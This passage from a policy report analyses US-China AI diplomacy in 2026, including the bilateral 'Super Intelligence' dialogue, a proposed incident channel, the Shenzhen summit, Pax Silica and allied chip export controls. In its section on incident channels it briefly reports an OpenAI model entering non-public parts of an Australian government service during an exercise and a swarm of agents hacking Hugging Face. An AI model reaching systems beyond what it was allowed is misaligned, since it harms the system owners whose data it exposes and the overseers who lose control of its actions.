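This gave the administration two reasons to approach China. A Chinese company might build a comparable model within months and publish its weights, so keeping Mythos private would only briefly delay public access to such a model. The threat to banks also brought the problem to Bessent, who already led the economic negotiations with Beijing. The link between Mythos and the summit is partly an inference from timing, but it is also consistent with the subject of Bessent's proposed protocol on non-state actors.

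Trump's visit to China from 13 to 15 May was the first by a US president in nine years. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, neither government's account of the leaders' meeting explicitly mentioned technology. News reports differ on how firm any agreement on AI talks was. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described an agreement to launch government talks. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) said the leaders discussed the idea but did not formalise it.

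Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, called the summit's vaguely worded outcome "a mutually useful ambiguity", since Washington could advertise deals and Beijing could advertise a doctrine of "strategic stability". Chinese scholars were more hopeful about AI, and Fudan University (2026) argued that the summit had moved it into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. But in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

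The two governments took another four months to hold a meeting. In that time Washington restricted foreign access to some American models, and its dispute with China over distillation worsened. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Beijing called the accusation groundless, but the talks went ahead.

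### The September talks and the two texts

Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York on 20 September. Most of the agenda was about trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered AI in a single sentence at the end. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

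China's Commerce Ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. It was the first only under that mechanism, since the Geneva meeting had taken place two years earlier. The Trump administration had in effect started again, with different officials and through a different channel.

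Trump and Xi sent conflicting signals about AI in Washington. On 24 September, hours before they met, Trump wrote of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi then stood beside him and called for AI to stay under human control. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) noted that Xi's main requests also included looser chip controls. In its account of the talks, quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), China proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

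The governments published separate lists of results when Xi's visit ended. On AI they are close, but they are not identical.

| Subject | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" the dialogue | The sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
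| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" | No mention of a change of name |

The difference in names is probably harmless, though it could cause trouble if an official later argued that an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident". The dates also leave a little room for dispute, because a meeting in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one.

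The two texts share more serious omissions. Neither defines an incident or specifies who would send or receive a warning, how soon it must arrive, or what the other government should do with it. Neither mentions testing models before release or the protocol on non-state actors that Bessent had proposed in May. Neither government promises to refrain from anything. A memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries was also unfinished. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that they agreed to conclude it "as soon as possible".

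American officials quickly set limits on the dialogue. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as writing that it must not "drift toward global governance". This rules out the part of China's agenda that would place AI under international institutions, but leaves room for warnings and technical exchanges between the two governments.

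### What an incident channel would need

Two accidents in the summer of 2026 show why the missing definition matters. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. In July, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

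The September texts don't say whether Washington should have warned Beijing about either event. Neither involved an attack on China. But agents that can break into one company's systems can break into others, and a Chinese security team that saw them coming from American servers might mistake them for a US government operation. A prompt call could prevent that, but it could also reveal to China a weakness in an American company's safeguards, and some officials in Washington would object to that.

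Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel would need designated contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents. He sees an advantage in starting here because the two governments can recognise that they share vulnerabilities without trusting each other strategically. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. That seems right, since officials who have never tested a line are unlikely to trust a message on it during an apparent attack.

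US-China hotlines have a discouraging record. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. These failures were more political than technical. Chinese officials often wait for the leadership to decide on a position before they speak to foreigners, and refusing a call can be a form of protest.

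Private companies will often learn of AI incidents before governments do, a difficulty that mostly doesn't arise with military accidents. Lim and Kok point out that the plan gives companies no role. Unless each government requires its developers to report serious incidents quickly, the channel could carry warnings only after the news was public. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore thinks the channel is easy to create but doubts that the governments will use it effectively.

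### The November exchange

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent raised expectations for the coming summit in Shenzhen. He said it would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his warning that the countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. The testing agenda went beyond the September texts, but it was an American agenda, and China's public summary did not list these subjects.

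A week later, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the exchange or said who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. News accounts of the summit describe remarks by the leaders and Bessent, but do not mention a session where specialists compared testing methods.

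It is therefore unclear whether the promised exchange took place. The governments may count the Shenzhen summit itself as the exchange, which would meet the deadline in both texts. Officials may also have met privately. Either way, no public record shows that they exchanged testing practices or agreed on procedures for the channel. Private talks between specialists can still be useful, but outsiders cannot tell whether they happened.

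### What was written and what was said at Shenzhen

The source for the summit's best-known result, an agreement that humans should stay involved in military decisions, is Bessent's CNBC interview. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In its own account, China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which Xi had already said in Washington.

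Bessent also described the agreement in more than one way. According to AsiaOne, he said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first rule is broader. For example, warships carry guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles, because a human might react too slowly. Such a gun would break the first rule if it were read strictly, but one defensive shot is probably not a "major military action".

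The word "involved" is just as vague. It could mean that an officer chooses each target, approves a machine-generated list of targets, or switches the system on. US military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and does not ban autonomous weapons. Under the weaker readings, neither country's armed forces would have to change what they do.

Trump's position is also unclear. In Shenzhen he warned against global regulation, yet he also said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), though he gave no details. The two statements are compatible if he wants a bilateral deal with China and no wider treaty, which would leave allies and the United Nations with little say.

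Oral agreements have some use because they are quick and let leaders test an idea without committing their bureaucracies. But a written record lets others check what was agreed. Anyone can compare the two governments' accounts of the Lima meeting and find the same principle in both. After Shenzhen, a Chinese general who ignored the understanding on military AI could truthfully say that Beijing had never published it.

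### What Beijing wants

China's official documents state fairly consistent aims. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control and for developers to make their systems easier to monitor and trace, which overlaps with Western safety proposals. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and the use of "technological monopolies" to disrupt supply chains. These objections are plainly aimed at export controls and at coalitions such as Pax Silica.

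Beijing also wants to be a main author of any global rules. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and China launched it a year later with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents the organisation to poorer countries as a way to share AI instead of depending on a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member of the organisation, warned at the UN Security Council in September 2026 that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads that as a criticism of US chip controls.

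The organisation gives China an alternative if talks with Washington fail, and it strengthens Beijing's claim to speak for countries outside the American coalition. It could also make a bilateral agreement harder to reach. The United States refuses to support global governance of AI, while China has told its partners that a small group of powerful countries should not set the rules, a message that a deal between only Washington and Beijing would contradict.

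Status is another Chinese aim. The first item in Xinhua's list of September results is a relationship of "strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. A regular dialogue on AI confirms that the United States treats China as an equal in the field. According to Asia Times (2026), commentators in Chinese state media said that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that it would tighten its controls regardless. Both these commentators and American sceptics suspect the other country of using the talks as a tactic.

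*Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim, Loke and colleagues, 2025) analyses more than 40 US and Chinese government and company documents in their original languages. It finds overlapping concerns about the reliability of AI systems and the difficulty of seeing how algorithms reach their results. This overlap suggests some subjects for technical talks. It is weaker evidence about what either government would accept, because the two sides can name the same risk and still disagree completely about who should inspect whom.

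Unofficial meetings have gone further than government talks. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. Among other things, a system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, help build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. The participants included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton from Canada and Andrew Yao from China. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have also run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019.

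Such groups can give officials shared vocabulary and ideas ready to use, as the Brookings and Tsinghua experts did when they wrote a glossary of AI terms in both languages. But scientists who attend these meetings are more worried about AI than most people in power, and they don't have to defend an agreement to an army or a chip company. Their consensus shows that an agreement is technically imaginable, although the governments have been willing to promise much less in their own texts.

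### Safety or chips

Sceptics think Beijing talks about safety to win access to chips. China's reported position in Geneva supports this view, as does Xi's inclusion of chip controls among his requests in September 2026. The official Chinese documents also treat restrictions on technology as a governance problem. American negotiators should expect chip controls to come up whenever the two sides meet.

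In September, China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel while the main chip controls stayed in place, and it went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting despite new controls. It would have had little reason to do this if it wanted only chips. Beijing no longer seems to make relief from the controls a condition of every conversation about AI safety.

This does not prove that safety is now China's main motive. China gave up nothing by agreeing to talk, and doing so improved its image and may have helped to keep the trade truce going. The events of autumn 2026 show that Beijing will accept easy commitments without getting chips in return, but not what it would want for a difficult one, such as a limit on open-weight models.

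Evidence from inside China suggests the concern is partly real. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group, that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. The government's national emergency plan now covers AI safety. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee issued a revised safety framework that discusses loss of human control and the use of AI to help make weapons. These statements are aimed mainly at Chinese officials and companies, so they are harder to dismiss as diplomacy than a speech in Washington would be.

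They are also limited as evidence. The framework is voluntary, and many of China's binding AI rules cover censorship, fraud and the labelling of synthetic content. A regulator that is strict about political speech may still be relaxed about cyberattacks on foreigners. Leading Chinese developers also still publish powerful models, and the government could restrict this if it thought the danger was great enough.

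How each government uses the incident channel is a better test than what it says. A Chinese official who warned Washington about a dangerous Chinese model would embarrass a Chinese company and get no chips in return. The sceptical view will look much weaker if Beijing names contacts, takes part in drills and sends such warnings, but it will look right if Beijing brings up export controls whenever officials try to write procedures. China can apply the same test to the United States, whose companies have had the most serious publicly known accidents.

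### Who speaks for each government

The Treasury Department now leads the talks for the United States. Bessent sees Trump often and knows the Chinese negotiators, but his department does not specialise in testing AI models. The government's main testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls. Bessent publicly described differences between Treasury and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over those controls, but played them down after Shenzhen. The State Department runs the coalition that Beijing objects to, and the armed forces would have to carry out any rule on military AI.

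China divides the work similarly. He Lifeng oversees economic policy, and the Foreign Ministry handled the Geneva talks. The Cyberspace Administration regulates chatbots, while other ministries manage industry and scientific research. The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi leads, so an economic negotiator can't commit them to rules on autonomous weapons. An agreement on that subject depends on Xi personally or on separate military talks.

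Security agencies are an obstacle in both capitals. In Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), former US officials argue that talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a good argument for an American audience, but Chinese security officials would fear giving Washington that insight, and American officials would worry about what China might learn. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, which is close to the rule Knight and Singer propose.

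Putting AI inside the trade talks is the most questionable choice in the new arrangement. It ensures regular meetings and senior attention, which the Geneva process lacked. It also puts safety and export controls in the same negotiations, which McGuire, Sheehan, and MacCarthy and Schonander all advise against. A trade dispute could now end the AI talks too. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments extended their trade truce in September by only two months.

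A separate group of technical officials, with members from both countries' testing bodies, would reduce this risk. It could report to Bessent and He without depending on the progress of tariff talks. Neither government has announced such a group. Without one, the next change of president or treasury secretary could force the talks to start over, as happened after 2024.

### Results so far

The table lists what the talks have produced. The criteria are whether each promise has a published procedure and whether either government has reported acting differently because of it.

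| Promise | Form | Published procedure | Reported change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Written in both governments' accounts | None | None, though it made China's position public |
| A protocol to keep dangerous AI from non-state actors (May 2026) | Bessent's statement to the press | None | None |
| The SI Dialogue (September 2026) | Written in both governments' accounts | A deadline for the next exchange only | AI became a regular subject of high-level meetings |
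| The incident channel (September 2026) | Written in both governments' accounts | None | No known use |
| Humans take part in major military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent's statement to the press | None | None |

By this measure, bilateral talks have produced little in three years. One reason is that officials have kept changing topics. They moved from non-state actors in May to incident warnings in September, then to model testing and military decisions in November, without finishing work on any of them. Each summit created pressure for a new announcement, while the slower work on the previous one had no comparable deadline.

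The talks may have had benefits that the public cannot see, since officials who have met can call one another and may defuse a crisis quietly. They have also required few concessions, as the United States has not publicly given up any chip controls in exchange for talks on AI. Poor results from so little effort do not show that a more serious attempt would fail, especially as the two governments have not yet held regular meetings between technical specialists.

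Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Naming the officials who will answer the incident channel and agreeing on a date to test it would give the two countries their first working procedure on AI. These steps would be less newsworthy than another statement about human control, but such a statement would add almost nothing to what the two countries have already said.

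## What allied groupings on AI have produced, 2020 to 2026

The United States has cooperated with its partners on AI for longer than it has talked about AI with China. The United States and its partners have written standards, restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China and begun to coordinate their supply chains. Only the restrictions on machine sales are legally binding, under each country's own export law.

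| Grouping | Began | Members | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI | 2020 | 14 countries and the EU at first, 44 members after a merger in 2024 | Expert reports |
| G7 Hiroshima process | 2023 | The G7 countries and the EU | A voluntary code of conduct, and reports by companies |
| Controls on chipmaking machines | 2023 | The United States, the Netherlands and Japan | National export rules |
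| Network of AI safety institutes | 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | Joint tests of models |
| Pax Silica | 2025 | 24 countries and the EU, with Taiwan as a partner | Declarations, planned working groups and pilot projects |

### Standards and testing

Canada and France proposed the Global Partnership on AI in 2018 as a panel of experts to advise governments, much as the UN's climate panel does. The first Trump administration initially stayed out because it feared the group would encourage heavy regulation, but agreed to join in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, then the government's chief technology officer, presented the group as a way for democracies to respond to China's use of AI for surveillance. The experts wrote reports on subjects such as data and the future of work, but members did not have to act on them. In 2024 the partnership merged with the AI programme of the OECD, a group of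 mostly rich countries.

The G7 began its Hiroshima process in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. That October it published a code of conduct under which companies developing advanced AI should test their models before and after release, report serious incidents, protect model weights from theft and help people recognise AI-generated content. In 2025 the OECD began collecting companies' reports on how they follow the code. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Outsiders can use the reports to compare companies' practices, but nobody checks what the companies write, and a company that ignores the code faces no penalty.

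The safety institutes, government bodies whose specialists test AI models, do more technical work. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. A year later, nine countries and the EU launched a network of such bodies in San Francisco, without China as a member. In a first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1, to see how differences in method affected the results. Later exercises covered AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and languages other than English. Governments need this work before they can rely on each other's tests.

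The change of government in Washington soon affected the network. In February 2025 the United States and Britain both declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, which China did sign. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that month, and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the network also dropped the word "safety" and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The joint testing continued, so the new name may not matter much. But the allied programme depends on who is US president almost as much as the talks with China do.

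Allied institutes can test Chinese open-weight models without Beijing's permission, as US government researchers did with DeepSeek's. They can then warn companies in their own countries about any problems they find, but they can't make a Chinese developer fix them.

### Denying chipmaking machines to China

The allies' most consequential cooperation on AI has been restricting China's access to chipmaking machines. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped ASML from shipping its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and many chipmaking machines to China. Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell similar machines there, so American companies risked losing customers to them. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish its terms.

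Japan began to control 23 more types of equipment in July 2023. In September, almost 11 months after the American rules, the Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, partly because Chinese chipmakers were stocking up.

Three days after the Dutch government published its export rules, Beijing announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, would require licences. The timing suggests retaliation against allies for following Washington, although Beijing cited national security.

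Washington has also used exemptions to reward countries that adopt similar controls. In December 2024 it extended its rules to more foreign-made chipmaking machines but exempted those from Japan and the Netherlands because both countries had their own controls. The exemption avoided a quarrel with them but left gaps. The machines need spare parts and regular maintenance, for instance, and Dutch and Japanese companies could still do much of this work in China's advanced chip plants, where American engineers may not.

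The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would press the Netherlands and Japan to close such gaps. If they did not match American controls, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' machines. It could probably do so, because the machines contain American technology. ASML, for example, makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego.

The bill might get results faster than the 2023 negotiations did, but it would weaken the allies' own reasons to cooperate, and CoCom's history suggests that controls leak when a government enforces them half-heartedly. The request is also harder to defend because Trump announced on 8 December 2025, four days before the launch of Pax Silica, that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. A Dutch minister could reasonably ask why ASML should give up Chinese revenue when Nvidia does not have to.

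### Pax Silica's members and promises

Counts of Pax Silica's founders differ. The Hudson Institute lists seven countries that signed on 12 December 2025: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and Britain. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined in January 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) explains that the Netherlands and Taiwan took part as partners without signing, in the Netherlands' case despite repeated American approaches.

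The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* is just over a page long and mostly records what its signatories "recognize", "believe" and "encourage". They want to reduce their "excessive dependencies", discourage dumping (selling below a fair price to drive out competitors) and cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology. They don't name China, and they mention "trustworthy systems" but make no commitment on AI safety. They do say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, a phrase that became important six months later.

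Helberg told the Hudson Institute in January that the members had roughly 76% of the world's chipmaking capacity. That figure is hard to reach without Taiwan, which had not signed. He also said the group was an "America strategy", not a "China strategy", though in the same talk he complained about "a country" that floods world markets to drive out its competitors.

Ten countries joined Pax Silica in the week of a summit in Washington on 25 June 2026, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) lists Germany, Argentina and the Netherlands among the new signatories. The Netherlands, home of ASML, had been the most important absentee after Taiwan. The EU also joined, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

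At the same summit, 35 countries endorsed a separate statement on AI opportunity that favoured pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Helberg said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. So the signatories have agreed on a direction for AI policy, but it is away from the binding tests and limits that a safety coalition would need.

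### Money and projects

Pax Silica's projects include a workforce programme with Stanford University and Pax Pass, which would give approved companies faster processing when they ship AI hardware and minerals through Panama. Pax Pass would use cryptographic records to verify where cargo came from and who had handled it, and AI to assess which shipments are risky. Bean points out that such tracking could also help governments enforce export controls on chips. If it works, it would give them a way to trace shipments that CoCom lacked. CoCom learned of the Toshiba sale either by luck or because Soviet submarines had become quieter.

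In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for the cargo system, with an eight-day application period in August. By mid-November the outlet had found no confirmed winner, though it noted that one might have been chosen.

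Even the full $300 million would be small for the industry it is meant to protect, where one advanced chip plant can cost $20 billion. The department hopes public money will attract much larger sums from investors such as Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the UAE's Mubadala. After the June summit, Bean found few tangible results and urged the administration to announce specific investments by the group's first anniversary, in December 2026.

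Partner governments also answer to voters, who may oppose joint projects. The United States wants to build an industrial and AI hub in the Philippines about the size of 3,000 football fields, and Maxwell reported that tens of thousands of Filipinos protested against it. Building a site of that size takes much longer than signing a declaration because it requires land, power and years of local consent.

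### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States and nine Pax Silica participants signed in November, according to the State Department's release, carried by Targeted News Service. The nine were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The signatories made up fewer than half of the group's members and included no EU country.

The declaration goes further than the founding text because it defines what the signatories want to protect. Times of Oman describes two categories:

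- Sensitive technologies are goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing methods whose theft or transfer could give a hostile country a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic power.
- Critical infrastructure covers the ports, transport, communications, energy networks and digital platforms on which AI supply chains rely.

Helberg had asked for shared definitions like these in January, giving the example of discovering that a foreign military owned a partner's biggest port. Agreeing on the categories took ten months, a reasonable pace for diplomacy. But the signatories have not published a list of specific machines, chips or ports, which customs officers need.

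The declaration proposes five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in important parts of the economy
- cooperation across the supply chain
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply-chain security
- the security and resilience of AI.

The Pax Silica declaration is not binding. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that it creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like obligations, and leaves specific measures to later decisions. The signatories call for stronger enforcement of national policies, but each keeps its own. CoCom had an agreed list of controlled goods and required members to approve exceptions jointly. Pax Silica has neither a list nor such a rule, although a working group could write a list if its members wanted one.

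### The order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The National reported that the order covered "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside", so it applied to a German engineer in California as well as a bank in Tokyo. According to Anthropic, Commerce Department officials feared that someone might compromise the models and misuse them. The company switched both models off for everyone. It probably had little choice, because companies that sell access online do not usually know their users' nationality.

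The order interrupted work that helped allies defend themselves. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report, says the organisations with early access to Mythos were in more than 15 countries and included health, power, water and communications providers. The EU was still seeking access to study what the model could do.

The order came three days before the G7 leaders met in Évian. At the opening dinner on 15 June, several delegations raised the idea of letting "trusted partners" use the restricted models, mainly with Commerce Secretary Lutnick but also with other American officials. One diplomat said these partners could be countries or companies.

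If Washington approved companies one at a time, it could check each one's security, but a French bank might get a model that the French government could not. Approving whole countries would give allied governments a recognised status, but Washington would have to rely on their security and their checks on users. Either way, foreign customers would need Washington's permission for a service they had previously bought without it.

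Two days later the leaders had lunch with the heads of the main AI companies. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that governments and companies were coming together around a US-led forum of democracies, and that helping to create safety standards could be a way to ensure "continued access to the frontier models". Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* noted that other companies in the room did not immediately say what they had discussed, so this is one company's account. Still, it describes the most promising bargain in the allied record, in which allies would accept common safety rules and the United States would give them dependable access in return.

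Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that AI companies should not write the rules alone and that voluntary rules would amount to suggestions. It cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. Countries that ignore its standards can end up on a blacklist that makes foreign banks wary of them. The task force is also a useful precedent for agreeing on rules among allies first and bringing in rivals later. A small group of mostly rich democracies wrote its standards, exclusion was damaging, and China accepted the standards when it joined in 2007.

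However, China could join the task force without changing its political system or giving up military power, and it needed foreign banks. It needs American AI models much less, because it has its own. The threat of losing access would work better on countries in between, though even they could turn to Chinese open-weight models.

The Trump administration later reversed part of the order but never accepted that the order conflicted with its coalition. At the Pax Silica summit on 25 June, a State Department representative said American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive". Helberg said a careful release protected "friends and partners around the world" from attack. His argument has some merit, since a model that finds software flaws is dangerous to allies if a criminal gets hold of it. But the same argument would justify consulting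 allies about the release, and the order took them by surprise.

G7 ministers took up AI again at a meeting in October, and Canada has proposed an international safety body. To repair the damage, either effort would have to settle which partners qualify, how much warning they get before a restriction, and whether a hospital or power company can keep a model it already relies on. Washington decided these matters alone in June. General promises of access will not be enough, since six of the G7's seven members had already heard such a promise in June or earlier, and the founding text of Pax Silica contained another.

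### What allies offer and what they want

Besides the makers of chips and chipmaking machines, the Atlantic Council lists partners that could contribute minerals (Australia), engineers (India), chip design (Israel and Britain), telecoms equipment (Sweden), and energy and capital (the Gulf states). Each could help the United States depend less on China, but few could do much to restrain it. Restraining China requires control of something it cannot easily replace, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan hold most of the things that qualify.

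In return, partners want access to American technology on equal terms and a share of the business. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips. India, Singapore and the UAE were in the second tier, and they objected to a policy of keeping them at least a generation behind. The Trump administration dropped the rule, but its own programme for exporting American AI seems to exclude foreign companies as suppliers, which the Atlantic Council thinks makes it less attractive to partners.

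The Elcano Royal Institute argues that the lack of a common policy on chips weakens Europe's bargaining power, even though the whole industry depends on ASML's chipmaking machines. If European countries bargained together, they could ask for guaranteed access to AI models in exchange for tighter controls on those machines. Bargaining separately makes it easier for Washington to pressure them one by one.

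### Why allies hesitate

Tariffs have damaged trust most widely. In 2025 Trump imposed them on nearly every American ally. Japan, South Korea and the EU each accepted a rate of 15% on most of their exports, and Japan also promised $550 billion of investment in the United States. In January 2026 Trump threatened further tariffs on eight European countries because they opposed his demand for Greenland. The eight included Britain and the Netherlands, which makes the chipmaking machines that US policy on China depends on. He dropped the threat within days.

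Allies also fear that Washington will settle with Beijing without consulting them, and the Dutch have already experienced something similar. In September 2025, a new American rule was about to bring Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, under US restrictions because its owner was Chinese. The Dutch government took control of the company, citing the risk that its technology would leave Europe. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers ran short of simple but essential chips. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, the United States suspended its rule and China let shipments resume. The Dutch government suspended its order three weeks later.

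The Busan deal only partly explains the outcome, because Dutch and Chinese officials also negotiated with each other. The Netherlands gained from the truce, but it had taken a serious risk in a dispute that American policy had intensified, and the United States and China settled the most important part between themselves. An ally that expects this to happen again has good reason to hesitate the next time Washington asks for a costly restriction.

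The June order also raises the worry that relying on American models could be as risky as relying on Chinese supplies. Pax Silica's members promised each other to reduce excessive dependencies, and some may now apply that promise to the United States.

None of this has stopped allies from joining. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands signed up to Pax Silica less than two weeks after the order, which is good evidence that irritation with Washington does not keep partners out of a group that requires little of them. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to expensive measures. The best evidence on those is the machine controls, where the Netherlands and Japan did follow the US, but almost a year late and with exceptions that suited their companies.

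### Countries that join both camps

Many governments would prefer not to choose between the United States and China. The National lists Kazakhstan as a member of Pax Silica, and Fortune (2026) names it as a founder of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. China offers practical help to the organization's members and other developing countries. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years and access for 30 countries to a Chinese AI weather-warning system.

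The State Department drafted a letter in August to try to stop this. According to *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026), the draft was addressed to the 35 signatories of the June statement and read, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Making countries choose might make the coalition more coherent, but it could also make it smaller, because a country that gets weather warnings from China and a declaration from the United States may choose China. The members that matter most for chips had never joined the Chinese body, so the United States would gain little from the countries it forced to choose.

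### How Beijing has responded

China's Foreign Ministry has objected to each step in similar terms. Asked about the draft letter, spokesperson Lin Jian said that China opposed "camp-based confrontation" and that every country could choose its own partners (Xinhua, *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI*, 2026). In September, another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded to a question about the cargo project in Panama by saying that exclusive groups would hold back poorer countries (Xinhua, *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development*, 2026). After San Francisco, the ministry repeated that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI.

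The state-run Science and Technology Daily made a more practical case in *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, arguing that supply chains without China would cost more and take longer to build, and that companies elsewhere would lose a large market. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but Dutch and Korean companies have also complained about lost sales.

Beijing's actions have been milder than its words. It threatened nobody in its Panama statement and has announced no penalty for joining Pax Silica. It reacted much more strongly to measures that harmed its interests, restricting exports of gallium and germanium after the Dutch controls of 2023, and of rare earths within two weeks of the American ownership rule of September 2025.

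### November 2026 as a test

The Shenzhen summit went ahead in November 2026, although the San Francisco signing and the new chip controls both came within four days of it. On the eve of the meeting, Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, reported that Xi was promoting cooperation on AI. This suggests that a coalition of allies does not make talks with China impossible.

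The case shows little more than that a declaration by allies does not automatically end talks, because China had other strong reasons to hold the meeting. It was hosting that week's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and cancelling would have embarrassed Xi. The two leaders also discussed tariff cuts on roughly $60 billion of trade, Chinese purchases of American farm goods and a trade truce that expires in January, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Beijing might have tolerated a lot to protect the summit and the trade talks.

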